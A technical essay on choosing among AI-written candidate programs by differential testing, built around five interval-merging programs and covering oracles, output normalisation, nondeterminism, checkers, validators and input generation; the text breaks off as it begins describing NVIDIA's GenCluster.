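# Resolving Conflicts Between AI-Written Programs by Running Them on Generated Tests

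## What running two programs can and cannot settle

An AI model that receives the same programming task several times usually writes several different programs, and those programs do not always behave alike. Differential testing is a way of finding out where they part: run several programs meant to do the same thing on the same input, and compare what they do. Engineers used it on compilers and database systems long before models wrote code. It suits AI-written programs well, since, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, point out, programs sampled from one prompt share one intended function, and differences come from the randomness in how a model picks its next word. (That is a little too tidy. A vague prompt also lets two programs implement two different readings of it.)

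A *candidate program* is one of several programs that one or more AI models wrote for the same task. The *specification* states what the program should do, and can be a sentence, a document, some examples or a formal description. A *generated input* is an input that a model, a script or a fuzzer produces without an expected output. A fuzzer is a tool that produces inputs in bulk, often by mutating earlier ones.

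### One task, five programs

The task that serves as the example throughout reads: given text such as `[(1, 4), (2, 6)]`, return the overlapping intervals merged, in increasing order. That sentence is the whole specification. The stretch from 1 to 4 overlaps the stretch from 2 to 6, so the answer for the text in the sentence is `[(1, 6)]`. Suppose a model returns five candidates, A to E. Program A looks like this in Python:

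```python
import ast

def merge(text):
    intervals = sorted(ast.literal_eval(text))
    merged = []
    for start, end in intervals:
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

It reads the text as plain data, sorts the intervals by where they start, and walks through them. When the next start is at most the current end, it merges the two intervals and keeps the larger end. The other four depart from A as follows:

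- B merges only when the next start is strictly less than the current end (`<` where A has `<=`).
- C is A without the sort.
- D is A, except that it takes the next interval's end instead of the larger of the two ends.
- E returns what A returns, but its running time grows with the square of the number of intervals, and it evaluates the input text as code.

On the one example that the task supplies, all five return `[(1, 6)]`.

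### The missing answer key

Deciding which of the five is right on some other input takes an *oracle*, a way of telling whether an output is right for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) formally defines a test oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The function may be partial, giving no answer for some records. A check for crashes is partial because it rejects a run that crashed but gives no verdict on a run that returned a wrong number. The survey calls an oracle *sound* if it accepts only acceptable runs and *complete* if it accepts all of them, but in general no oracle is both.

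The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a usable way to tell whether a program's output is correct. A script can generate a million lists of intervals in a few minutes, but someone still has to know the right answer for each one. Formal specifications would help, but most testers don't have them. When no automatic source of answers is available, Barr and colleagues leave the judgment to a person.

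McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, considered judging test results the ugliest problem in testing, and even worse for random tests, because no one has worked out the expected results beforehand. At the computer maker DIGITAL, he worked around this by running each test through several C compilers and examining only the tests where the results differed or one compiler crashed or ran forever. His generator produced C source at seven levels of quality, from random characters to programs that compile, run and print their variables so that differences show. A script then shortened every test that had exposed a difference or failure, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few. This often took 10,000 or more compilations, which was worthwhile because computer time was more plentiful than human attention.

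The method found new compiler bugs every day, most of them in the comparison compilers rather than DIGITAL's own. Anyone who had assumed the comparison compilers were correct would have changed a good deal of working code to match them. A person still had to examine each shortened test to determine which compiler was wrong.

Barr and colleagues classify a second program used this way as a *pseudo-oracle*, a term Davis and Weyuker coined for an independently produced alternative version of the program under test. Candidate programs are pseudo-oracles for one another, but programs from one model are hardly independent. The same concern arose with human programmers in N-version programming, which deliberately builds several versions of a program.

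### Why reading the source is a poor substitute

The text of two programs is an unreliable guide to whether they behave the same way, even though comparing it would take less computation than running them. A and B differ by a single character but behave differently. E returns the same results as A, despite sharing little text with it.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) measures how similar two programs look and how similarly they behave. Surface similarity is the average of two measures, one based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other and one on how alike the syntax trees are. Functional similarity is the share of fuzzed inputs on which the outputs match. The first example pairs a palindrome checker with a copy in which `!=` is changed to `==`. Their surface similarity is 0.99 and their functional similarity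 is 0.00, though the functional score depends on the strings tried. On "abc", both versions return False, the altered copy because the middle letter equals itself. The second example pairs the same checker with a version that compares the string with its reverse. Their surface similarity is only 0.48, but their functional similarity is 1.00. Four widely used metrics that score code without running it all correlated with surface similarity, from moderately to very strongly.

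A language model that reads both programs judges them better than a text metric does, but it is still unreliable. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei et al., 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages, asking whether each pair was equivalent, meaning that the two programs produce identical outputs for all possible inputs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. In the two hardest categories the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The models also tended to call two programs inequivalent when the code had been heavily restructured, which is the A-and-E case.

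Those were the models of early 2025. A more recent comparison comes from Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, the name of their tool for running two programs against each other on fuzzed inputs. They set it against three model judges on 500 pairs in Python and Java. Half of the pairs were a reference and a copy with one small edit, and there the judges caught nearly every real difference. The other half were a reference and a separately written solution, which is much closer to the situation of candidate programs. On these the judges' detection rates fell:

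| Method | Non-equivalent pairs detected | Reported counterexamples that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 51% | 11% |
| DIFUZZI (runs the code) | 92% | 100% |

Both columns refer to the separately written pairs. Stronger models now exist and would presumably score higher. The tool's 100% is guaranteed by design, because it reports an input only after running both programs on it and confirming that the outputs differ. Running both programs on an input that a model proposes gives the same guarantee.

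### Three verdicts on a difference

A *distinguishing input* is a valid input on which two programs give different results. The text `hello` makes A and E fail with different error messages, but it is not a valid input. The task doesn't specify how programs should handle such text, so the difference has no bearing on which program to keep.

Finding a distinguishing input proves that the two programs differ, and anyone can repeat the proof by running them again. It does not prove which is right. Three verdicts are possible, and the interval programs supply one of each:

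| Input | Results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `[(1, 10), (2, 3)]` | A: `[(1, 10)]`; D: `[(1, 3)]` | One wrong: D has lost the stretch from 3 to 10 |
| `[(2, 3), (1, 10)]` | C: `[(2, 10)]`; D: `[(1, 3)]` | Both wrong: the answer is `[(1, 10)]` |
| `[(1, 4), (4, 6)]` | A: `[(1, 6)]`; B: `[(1, 4), (4, 6)]` | Both acceptable: the task does not say whether intervals that only touch overlap |

Recent work on AI-written code often leaves out the last row. He and colleagues write that when implementations of one specification differ on an input, at least one of them must contain a bug. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, build a theorem on the same idea. Let *E* be the probability that a freshly generated program gives the wrong output on a typical input, and *I* the probability that two freshly generated programs disagree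 on one. Then

*I* ≤ 2*E*.

If two programs disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, because they cannot both match the correct output. Each program errs with probability *E*, so the chance that at least one errs is at most 2*E*. If candidates disagree 10% of the time, the error rate is therefore at least 5%, and we can calculate this bound without knowing the correct outputs.

The theorem holds if every task has exactly one correct function. McKeeman had already met cases where this premise fails. The C standard leaves some constructs unspecified, undefined or up to the implementer, so two compilers may treat them differently and both conform. *CornerCase* (2026), which tests implementations of network protocols against each other, classes a discrepancy as uninteresting when the specification arguably allows several behaviours. For one-sentence tasks like the interval one, the verdict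 that both behaviours are acceptable should be common. It shows that the sentence leaves the behaviour open, and it may be the most useful result of the exercise, since the person who wrote the task can usually settle the question in a few seconds.

Forcing a choice between two programs is a problem when both are wrong. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) has a model pick the better of two outputs. In its example, three programs that should return the length of a string return 6, 5 and 4 for "Banana". Asked to choose between 5 and 4, the model picks one of them, although both are wrong. This does no harm in the paper's tournament, because the program that returns 6 beats both of the others, and the method assumes that a correct program is among the candidates. With only two wrong programs to choose from, that assumption fails and a wrong program wins.

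*BACE* (2026), a system that improves programs and tests side by side, delays choosing between conflicting outputs. When two programs give different outputs on an input, it stores two tests, one with each output as the expected result, and relies on later evidence to remove the incorrect one. *BACE* describes one of the two tests as necessarily incorrect, but both would be incorrect for C and D above.

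### What agreement leaves open

The five programs agree on the task's own example, even though four of them differ from one another. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen give a starker case, in which a program consisting only of `return 6` agrees with the correct program on "Banana". Testing a second word, "Apple", shows that it is wrong.

Testing more inputs makes a missed difference less likely but does not rule one out. Program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always finish with a correct answer for every pair of programs. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) concluded that a search for an input on which two programs differ must therefore rely on heuristics and will sometimes miss. The tool DIFUZZI, for example, aims for 1,000 distinct inputs per pair within a minute, and its inputs exercised on average 96% of the branches in the Python reference programs and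 99% in the Java ones. It still classified as equivalent 8% of the separately written pairs that the benchmarks' own tests could tell apart.

Agreement on random inputs gives a statistical bound on how often two programs disagree. If they disagree on more than a share ε of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Valentin and colleagues use this to work out how many samples a given confidence requires. To be 95% sure that the disagreement rate is at most 1%, one needs 299 inputs without a difference; for 0.1%, one needs 2,995. The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. For example, if the inputs are pairs of intervals whose endpoints are random whole numbers up to a million, the two intervals touch about once in 750,000 inputs, so A and B would very probably agree on all 2,995. With endpoints from 0 to 10, they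 disagree on about one input in eight.

Two programs can be fully equivalent and still be wrong. A and E return the same output on every valid input, but if whoever set the task wanted touching intervals kept apart, both would be wrong on `[(1, 4), (4, 6)]`. C and D would be wrong too, and only B, which disagrees with the others, would be right on this input.

Valentin and colleagues measured how often programs agree but are wrong. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Among tasks where at least one program was wrong, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. These percentages are not reliable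 estimates for a current model, because they are averages over models from 2025 and earlier, some of them small, and the benchmarks contain mistakes. But one would expect programs from the same source to sometimes agree on wrong answers.

### The procedure

1. Run every candidate under the same conditions, isolated from the rest of the machine, and record its outputs, errors and timeouts.
2. Generate valid inputs, including awkward ones such as touching, nested and unsorted intervals.
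3. Group the candidates that behave alike on all of them.
4. Search for distinguishing inputs, inside the groups as well as between them.
5. For each one, decide which output, if either, meets the specification, and ask a person where the specification is silent.
6. Return a program that survives, or none if the evidence is too thin.
7. Check its speed and security separately.

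## Running the programs so that their results can be compared

When we run five programs on fifty inputs, whether two programs "give the same result" depends on what we record about each run. A careless record can separate A from E, which return the same intervals on every valid input, or group together programs that a user would want to tell apart.

### What to record

Every run needs a sandbox, meaning a process or container that cannot reach the network, the experimenter's files or the other runs. Program E evaluates its input text as code, so if a generated input happened to contain a command to delete a file, the program would delete that file. Runs can also interfere with each other by accident. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had models write tests for four database systems, and one test tried to allocate so much memory that it left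 too little for other runs. They gave each container a fixed share of the machine's resources and stopped any test that ran longer than five minutes.

For a Python function, the code that records a run can be this small:

```python
def record(program, text):
    try:
        return ("ok", repr(program(text)))
    except Exception as error:
        return ("error", type(error).__name__)
```

A parent process kills the run after a time limit and writes `("timeout",)` instead. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) uses a similar scheme, which allows five seconds per run and rounds decimal numbers to six places. It keeps the class of an exception, such as `ValueError`, and drops its message, which may change from run to run.

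Some candidates are scripts that print an answer, and the tool by He and colleagues handles both scripts and functions. A script's recorded result should include its printed text and its exit code, the number a process returns when it ends. Without the exit code, a script that prints the right answer and then crashes looks the same as one that finishes cleanly.

Whether a program times out depends partly on the machine. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, gave each run two processor cores of its own, which keeps timings consistent. On a single laptop, rerunning each timed-out program alone with a longer limit gives much of the same benefit.

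### Deciding which differences to ignore

Raw outputs differ in ways that nobody cares about, so one normalises them before comparing. Each rule can err in both directions:

| What varies | False disagreement if the rule is strict | Real difference lost if the rule is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Line endings, trailing spaces | Windows and Unix line endings | Two trailing spaces make a line break in Markdown |
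| Capitals | `YES` and `Yes` | The task is to convert text to capitals |
| Decimal numbers | `0.30000000000000004` and `0.3` | `0.0000004` and `0.0000001` both round to zero at six places |
| Order in sets and dictionaries | `{'a': 1, 'b': 2}` and `{'b': 2, 'a': 1}` | The task asks for keys in order of first appearance |
| Order in lists | The task allows any order | The interval task asks for increasing order |
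| Container type | `[(1, 6)]` and `[[1, 6]]` | Python accepts a tuple as a dictionary key but not a list |

The two dictionaries in the table are equal in Python, but the five-line recorder above treats them as a disagreement because their `repr` text differs.

Decimal numbers cause the most trouble. Rounding can separate numbers that are almost identical. For example, 0.1234564999 and 0.1234565001 round to different sixth decimals. Treating numbers as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance avoids this, but then programs can't always be sorted into clean groups by result. With a tolerance of one millionth, 1.0000008 matches both 1.0 and 1.0000016, which do not match each other. Neither method helps when a tiny numerical difference changes an answer from yes to no, a problem that human programmers met in the Launch Interceptor experiment of the 1980s.

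Programming contests have used such rules for years. Wang and colleagues let a model pick from eight ready-made comparisons based on the output format. One compares the full text, including spaces. Another ignores white space, another ignores capitals in yes/no answers, and three compare decimals to within 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, in absolute or relative terms. It is better to store the raw output and normalise it only when comparing, since the first choice of rule is often wrong and rerunning everything is slow.

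### Crashes on inputs that should not exist

On the invalid text `hello`, program A raises a `ValueError` and E raises a `NameError`. Their results would still differ if the exception messages were dropped, because the classes are different. Recording every exception as "error" would make the results match, but it would also hide the difference between a program that rejects bad input on purpose, as some specifications require, and one that crashes by accident.

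Discarding every program that crashes favors sloppy programs over correct ones. Suppose that one generated input in twenty is invalid and that a correct program crashes on each of those. The probability that it runs on 50 inputs without crashing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so it will probably be discarded. A sloppy program that catches every error and returns an empty list is never discarded.

The share of invalid inputs may be higher than one in twenty. Wang and colleagues wrote validators, programs that check whether an input meets a task's constraints, for CodeContests, an older dataset. Only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated test cases passed. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the CodeContests tests for 7,538 problems rejected 46.3% of correct submissions and accepted only 7.7% of incorrect ones. They name invalid inputs as a frequent cause of these wrong rejections.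 In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, too, the voting rule that discards a program after any error did far worse than the rules that keep the rest of its results.

Crashes can also be treated more mildly, in two ways. Jiang and colleagues count a crash as a result like any other, so two programs that raise the same class of exception agree. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a crash as missing evidence and calls two programs compatible if they agree on every test where both return a value. Under this second rule, if P returns 3, Q crashes and R returns 4, then Q is compatible with both P and R, even though P and R contradict each other. A program that always crashes is compatible with every other program. *CoSPlay* therefore scores a group by the number of actual agreements inside it, not by its size alone.

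How to treat a crash depends on whether the input is valid. A crash on a valid input is a fault and should count against the program, while a crash on an invalid input should be ignored. If the input's validity is uncertain, the program should remain a candidate, with the crash recorded. When every candidate crashes on the same input, the input is probably invalid, though the candidates may share a bug.

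### Programs that differ from themselves

All of this assumes that a program does the same thing each time. Many do not, and each source of variation has its own remedy:

- Random numbers: fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator. Each program then repeats itself, but two correct programs can still differ, because they may draw the numbers in a different order.
- Hash order: Python by default scrambles the hashes of text strings anew in every process, so a set of strings can print in a different order each time. The setting `PYTHONHASHSEED` stops this. But a program whose answer depends on that order usually has a bug, and thirty repeats under one fixed setting will never reveal it. Vary the setting while testing, and fix it only to reproduce a failure.
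- Clocks: substitute a fixed date and time, and try awkward ones such as 29 February.
- Threads: running on one core reduces the number of ways in which threads can interleave, without removing them all.
- Network calls: block them, or replay stored replies. Replay breaks down when a second candidate sends a request that nobody stored.
- Calls to an AI model inside the program: replay works here too, with the same weakness. Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not guarantee identical replies.

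Leftover state is a less obvious reason for a program's results to change between calls. A Python function declared as `merge(text, merged=[])` reuses the same default list on every call, so it can be right the first time and wrong the second. Starting a fresh process for each input makes the results repeatable but hides this bug, so it helps to also run at least one test that calls each function twice in the same process.

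The best evidence on how often models write such code comes from a study of flaky tests, which both pass and fail on unchanged code. Berndt and colleagues ran each test 30 times and found 115 flaky ones among the tests that GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024, wrote. Of these, 72 were flaky because they relied on an order that the database does not guarantee, 12 because of leftover state, and 9 because of threads. Flaky tests made up less than 1% of the passing tests in every project, but the models also copied flakiness from existing tests. When the researchers added a check that passes or fails at random to those tests, it appeared in about two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. A model that writes a candidate program to fit an existing codebase could copy nondeterminism in the same way.

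In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) scanned far more code, about 180,000 test files written by AI agents and 25,000 written by people. They counted roughly 0.4 warning signs per file for agents and 0.3 for people, mostly file access and random values. These warning signs are patterns in the source code, not observed failures, so the counts show how exposed the tests are to the problem more than how large the problem is.

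### How many repeats are enough

The basic check is to run each program against itself. Suppose two programs behave identically, and on any input each gives its usual output on 95% of runs and a stray one on the other 5%. One run of each shows a difference up to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, and over 50 inputs a false difference is almost certain. Repeating the runs, and keeping the output that more than half of them give, brings the noise down:

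| Runs per program and input | False difference on one input, at most | On at least one of 50 inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.23% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 0.007% | 0.3% |

Seven runs are therefore enough to show whether a difference between the two programs is real. Only the inputs on which the programs differ in a single first pass need seven new runs.

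However, majority voting can hide defects. If the task has one right answer, a program that gives a stray output one time in twenty is defective, but voting makes it look identical to a steady one. Detecting the defect takes more runs than removing the noise. All *n* runs on an input agree with probability 0.95ⁿ, so it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one stray output. Five runs would miss the defect 77% of the time, and thirty would miss it 21% of the time. Berndt and colleagues chose thirty knowingly because they wanted to find the tests that fail often, and thirty runs detect a 15% failure rate with 99% probability.

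If the instability affects every input, running the whole list of 50 twice exposes it about 99% of the time and takes only 100 runs. Detecting the instability takes more runs when it affects just one input.

Rare race conditions, faults that appear only when threads interleave in certain orders, remain an unsolved problem. If such a fault appears once in 100,000 runs, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 300,000 independent runs. On a quiet machine the timing tends to repeat, so the runs are probably not independent. The sandbox makes this worse because a fixed share of the machine removes some of the competition for resources under which these faults appear. Varying the load and the number of cores helps, as do tools that force unusual thread orders, but no number of clean runs proves that a race is absent.

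### Programs that are meant to be random

When a task asks for randomness, a correct program has no usual output. Two correct programs that shuffle three items will produce different orders five times out of six, on average. One can leave such programs out, as Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen do, or compare how often each output occurs.

A correct shuffle of three items produces each of the six possible orders with probability 1/6. A common faulty version swaps each position with any position, including those already handled. This creates 27 equally likely paths, and because 27 is not divisible by six, the orders cannot be equally likely. Three have probability 4/27 and the other three 5/27. Every output is a valid order, so no single run reveals the fault. A chi-squared test can reveal it by comparing the two programs' counts with those expected if both had the same distribution. With the usual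 5% risk of a false alarm, the test needs about 2,000 runs of each program to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault. For numerical outputs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each program's results below every threshold. Testing on many inputs requires a stricter significance level for each, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests.

Programs that call models can also vary between runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats this variation in AI agents as normal behaviour that tests must accommodate. It uses a sequential statistical test, which evaluates the evidence after each run and stops once one hypothesis is sufficiently ahead. This saves runs, which matters when each one costs money.

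### Tasks with several right answers

Two correct programs that each give the same output on every run can also differ from each other, because some tasks accept more than one answer. For example, if the task is to put *n* courses in an order that respects their prerequisites, there can be as many as *n*! valid orders. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on the contest site Codeforces accept multiple answers, and *CodeElo* (2025) found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed special judging. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every such problem, so its results cover only the easier case of tasks with one correct answer.

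Comparing outputs directly can favor broken programs when a problem has several correct answers. For example, ten correct programs may return ten different orders, while three broken ones all return "impossible" and form the largest group.

The remedy is a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. For the course task it takes a few lines:

```python
def acceptable(courses, prerequisites, order):
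    place = {course: i for i, course in enumerate(order)}
    return (sorted(order) == sorted(courses) and
            all(place[a] < place[b] for a, b in prerequisites))
```

One then compares the checker's verdicts instead of the programs' outputs. Contest checkers usually also receive a reference answer, which is unavailable when one has only candidate programs. *Solvita* (2026) uses a model to write checkers that don't need a reference answer. If a task has only one correct answer, the checker computes it by slow brute force on small inputs. If there are several, it tests whether the output meets the task's conditions.

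*Solvita* prompts the model with the claim that verifying a solution is far easier than computing it. That is true for the course order, but not for a task such as "find the shortest route". A simple checker can confirm that a route is legal and add up its length, but it can't confirm that no shorter route exists. Having several candidates helps. If one returns a legal route of length 12 and another returns one of length 14, the second is wrong, whatever the true minimum is.

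Models tend to write checkers that reject too many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks and ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers, the best overall, accepted 67% and rejected 95%. In the records that the researchers analysed, at least 88% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every case of their task. Typically the checker imposed a condition that was not in the task, and the model's own tests of the checker either relied on the same mistaken assumption or never confirmed that any valid solution passed.

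Many of these tasks, such as changing a customer's booking or patching software, are harder to check than a list of courses. On the simplest kind, where the answer is a function call, acceptance averaged 79%. But Wang and colleagues also report that their contest checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, and *CP-SynC* (2026) counts cases in which model-written checkers reject a benchmark's own reference solutions. Models asked to judge outputs directly tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model judge of mathematics answers with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

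Checkers therefore need testing too. Wang and colleagues run each checker on the task's sample input and output, and send it back for repair if it rejects them. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) adds a second model pass to review the checker, and this raised the pass rate on 700 problems by 27.5%. Zhou and colleagues have a model write three checkers and 40 test cases, then keep the checker that judges the most cases correctly. With GPT-5, skipping this selection step raised wrong rejections only from 1.2% to 1.4%, so a strong model may write reliable checkers for contest problems with little help, at least when the checker is given a reference answer.

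When there is no reference answer, the candidate programs are the most convenient material for testing a checker, because they already produce varied outputs. If the checker rejects all of their outputs on an input with just two courses and one prerequisite, it makes sense to look for a bug in the checker before looking for one in the programs.

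## Generating the inputs

The single example in the interval task can't tell programs A to E apart, however carefully one records the runs. Any difference has to come from new inputs. Six sources are in common use:

| Source | Tends to find | Tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the task | Programs that misread the task or its format | Anything beyond the ordinary case | None |
| Inputs that a model writes directly | Well-known edge cases (empty, negative, repeated) | Large inputs, unusual combinations | One model call |
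| Categories that a model lists and then fills ("sketches") | The same edge cases, more evenly | Categories absent from the list | About 1,000 tokens |
| A generator script that a model writes | Combinations nobody listed, large inputs | Structures the script cannot produce | One model call, then almost nothing |
| Random values of the right type | Bugs that show on a fair share of inputs | Coincidences, such as two equal numbers | Almost nothing |
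| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Code behind rare conditions | Wrong results from code that other inputs already reach | Thousands of runs or more, and some set-up |

### Asking a model for inputs

Unlike a random generator, a model that writes inputs directly can read the task. Asked for ten lists of intervals, a current model would very probably include touching intervals, nested intervals and unsorted lists, because these are standard edge cases. Wang and colleagues point out that the inputs may still break the task's constraints, and that they stay small, since no model can write out a graph with a million vertices. Programs whose only fault is being too slow therefore pass the tests.

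With sketches, Jiang and colleagues generate inputs in two steps. They first ask the model for ten categories of input, each meant to trigger a different behaviour and each with one concrete example. They then ask for more values that follow the same pattern, bringing the total to five per category and fifty in all. For the interval task, the categories might include an empty list, touching intervals, nested intervals, duplicates and reverse order. Generating the fifty inputs took about a twentieth as many tokens as generating the fifty candidate programs. Sketches led to slightly better choices of final program than direct writing did, and both did better than random values or the task's own examples. But with one of the models, at least one of the four methods produced no usable inputs on 25 of 164 problems, so a pipeline needs a fallback.

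A generator script scales better, because one model call yields as many inputs as one likes. This one serves the interval task:

```python
import random

def generate(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    top = rng.choice([3, 10, 1_000_000])
    intervals = []
    for _ in range(rng.randint(0, 6)):
        start, end = sorted(rng.sample(range(top + 1), 2))
        intervals.append((start, end))
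    if intervals and rng.random() < 0.5:
        start = intervals[-1][1]
        intervals.append((start, start + rng.randint(1, top)))
    rng.shuffle(intervals)
    return repr(intervals)
```

The `if` statement makes one interval start where another ends in nearly half of the inputs. Without such a line, a script only generates random valid inputs. *Solvita* prompts for the same thing in general terms, requesting several structural families of input and different inputs for different seeds. Wang and colleagues have the model write about 20 commands for its script, covering small to large sizes and special cases, and then run each command with one or more seeds.

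Their results suggest that a few well-made inputs can test programs more reliably than many poor ones. With an average of 25 script-made inputs per problem, over 80% more problems had reliable verdicts than in the older CodeContests dataset, which had 101 inputs per problem, made largely by randomly changing existing ones. Part of that gain came from better checkers.

For small tasks, one can also list every small input instead of generating inputs at random. Whole-number endpoints from 0 to 3 allow six intervals, and so 43 lists of at most two intervals. Running the programs on all 43 separates A, B, C and D from each other. Compared with A, B gives a different output on eight lists, C on eleven and D on two. Zhou and colleagues combine such exhaustive small inputs with random and extreme ones and with inputs built to slow programs down. Leaving out the exhaustive inputs raised the share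 of wrong programs accepted from 1.3% to 1.7%, and leaving out the random and extreme ones raised it to 1.6%. These effects are small given the margin of 0.2 points on each figure, probably because the different kinds of input expose many of the same errors.

### Random values and mutation

A type-aware random generator draws values of each argument's declared type. For `merge(text)` the type is text, so the generator produces random strings, and almost none of them are lists of intervals. Someone has to specify that the text holds pairs of numbers.

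Even then, the range matters a lot. With two intervals and endpoints up to a million, C differs from A on about half of the inputs and D differs from it on about a third, so a dozen inputs will almost certainly expose both. As before, B almost never differs from A at this range. Small ranges make coincidences common, which is why the generator script above sometimes draws from 0 to 3. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 did something similar unprompted when it tested its own solution to a string problem on random strings of at most four letters, all *a* or *b*.

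Mutation makes new inputs by changing ones that already work. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a widely used version. A model writes some valid inputs, called seeds, to start a pool. The tool repeatedly picks an input from the pool at random, changes it in a way that keeps its type, and adds the result to the pool if it meets the program's stated conditions. For example, changing the 2 to a 4 in the task's own `[(1, 4), (2, 6)]` gives a touching pair. Mutation is far more likely to produce such a pair than drawing at random from a million numbers. *VeriScale* (2026) still uses this method, with a formal precondition to check whether inputs are valid. Few people who ask a model for a program can supply such a precondition.

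Mutation works poorly when constraints tie the parts of an input together. If the task requires a graph without cycles, adding one random edge can create a cycle.

### How coverage feedback works

Coverage-guided fuzzing is mutation with a memory:

1. Instrument the program, so that each run records which branches of the code it took.
2. Pick an input from the pool and change it at random.
3. Run the program on the changed input. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, add the input to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
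4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a program does something special when its four-byte input is the word `DATE`, and it checks the letters one at a time. Random guessing needs about 4.3 billion attempts, since there are 256⁴ possible inputs. A fuzzer that changes one random byte at a time can detect when the first letter is correct, because the program then goes on to check the second. The fuzzer saves that input and keeps changing it to find the next letter. Each letter takes about 1,024 attempts (four positions times 256 values), so the whole word takes about 4,096 if the fuzzer always works from the input it saved last. This advantage disappears if the program compares the whole word in one step, although some fuzzers also record how close the input came to matching.

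An input can cover every branch without revealing how the interval programs differ. On `[(1, 4), (2, 6), (8, 9)]`, program A takes all its branches as it starts a list, merges an overlap and starts a new interval after a gap. Yet A, B, C, D and E all return `[(1, 6), (8, 9)]` on this input. They differ in a comparison sign, a missing sort and a missing `max`, none of which adds a branch. A coverage-guided fuzzer that had already run this input would discard a touching or nested pair because neither reaches a new branch.

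Coverage-guided fuzzing is more useful with several candidate programs than with one. Coverage cannot guide a fuzzer to a case that a program's writer forgot, because the program has no code for it. But if another candidate handles that case separately, fuzzing that candidate produces an input that reaches it, and running the first program on that input exposes the omission. It therefore makes sense to fuzz every candidate and run all of them on the pooled inputs.

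This kind of fuzzing takes many runs, most of them uninformative, and produces many malformed inputs if the fuzzer changes raw bytes. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) recommends it as one way to find seeds when a task comes without tests, but acknowledges that it makes testing less efficient. For short functions like `merge`, writing the generator script is a better use of time.

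### Keeping invalid inputs out

An input outside the task's domain can make two correct programs disagree. For example, a mirror image of A would sort the intervals by their ends and process them from right to left. It would always agree with A on proper intervals. But on `[(6, 4), (5, 8)]`, where the first interval runs backwards, A returns `[(5, 8)]` and the mirror image returns `[(6, 4), (5, 8)]`. Neither is wrong, because the task has no correct output for a backwards interval.

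The usual defence against invalid inputs is to run a validator on each one. Wang and colleagues have one model agent write the generator and another write the validator. When the validator rejects an input, it reports which constraint the input broke, and the first agent revises the generator until every input passes.

Validators have bugs too, and Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, the agent understands a constraint but codes it wrongly. Running the validator on the task's sample inputs catches many of these bugs, because a correct validator must accept those inputs. In the second, the agent overlooks a constraint, and the researchers have no automatic remedy for this. For example, a validator that never checks for cycles still accepts the sample graph, so the sample inputs don't reveal the missing check.

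Zhou and colleagues test for overlooked constraints by choosing among three validators the same way they choose among checkers. They use 40 test inputs, of which 10 are valid and 30 are invalid but would become valid with a small change. This catches an overlooked constraint only if the model accounted for it when writing the 40 inputs. With GPT-5, skipping the selection made as little difference as it did for checkers. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) also gives the model a known correct program to help it interpret the task, but someone comparing candidate programs doesn't have one.

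If a task is vague, writing the validator may require deciding something the task leaves open, such as whether `(3, 3)` is an interval or whether the list may be empty. A validator containing the line `start < end` excludes `(3, 3)` without reporting that a choice was made.

### GenCluster: a vote among validators

Samadi and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built the most thorough version of this defence into GenCluster, a system for contest problems. They describe it in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). IOI is the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students whose problems come in subtasks, each with its own constraints. For every subtask, GenCluster works as follows:

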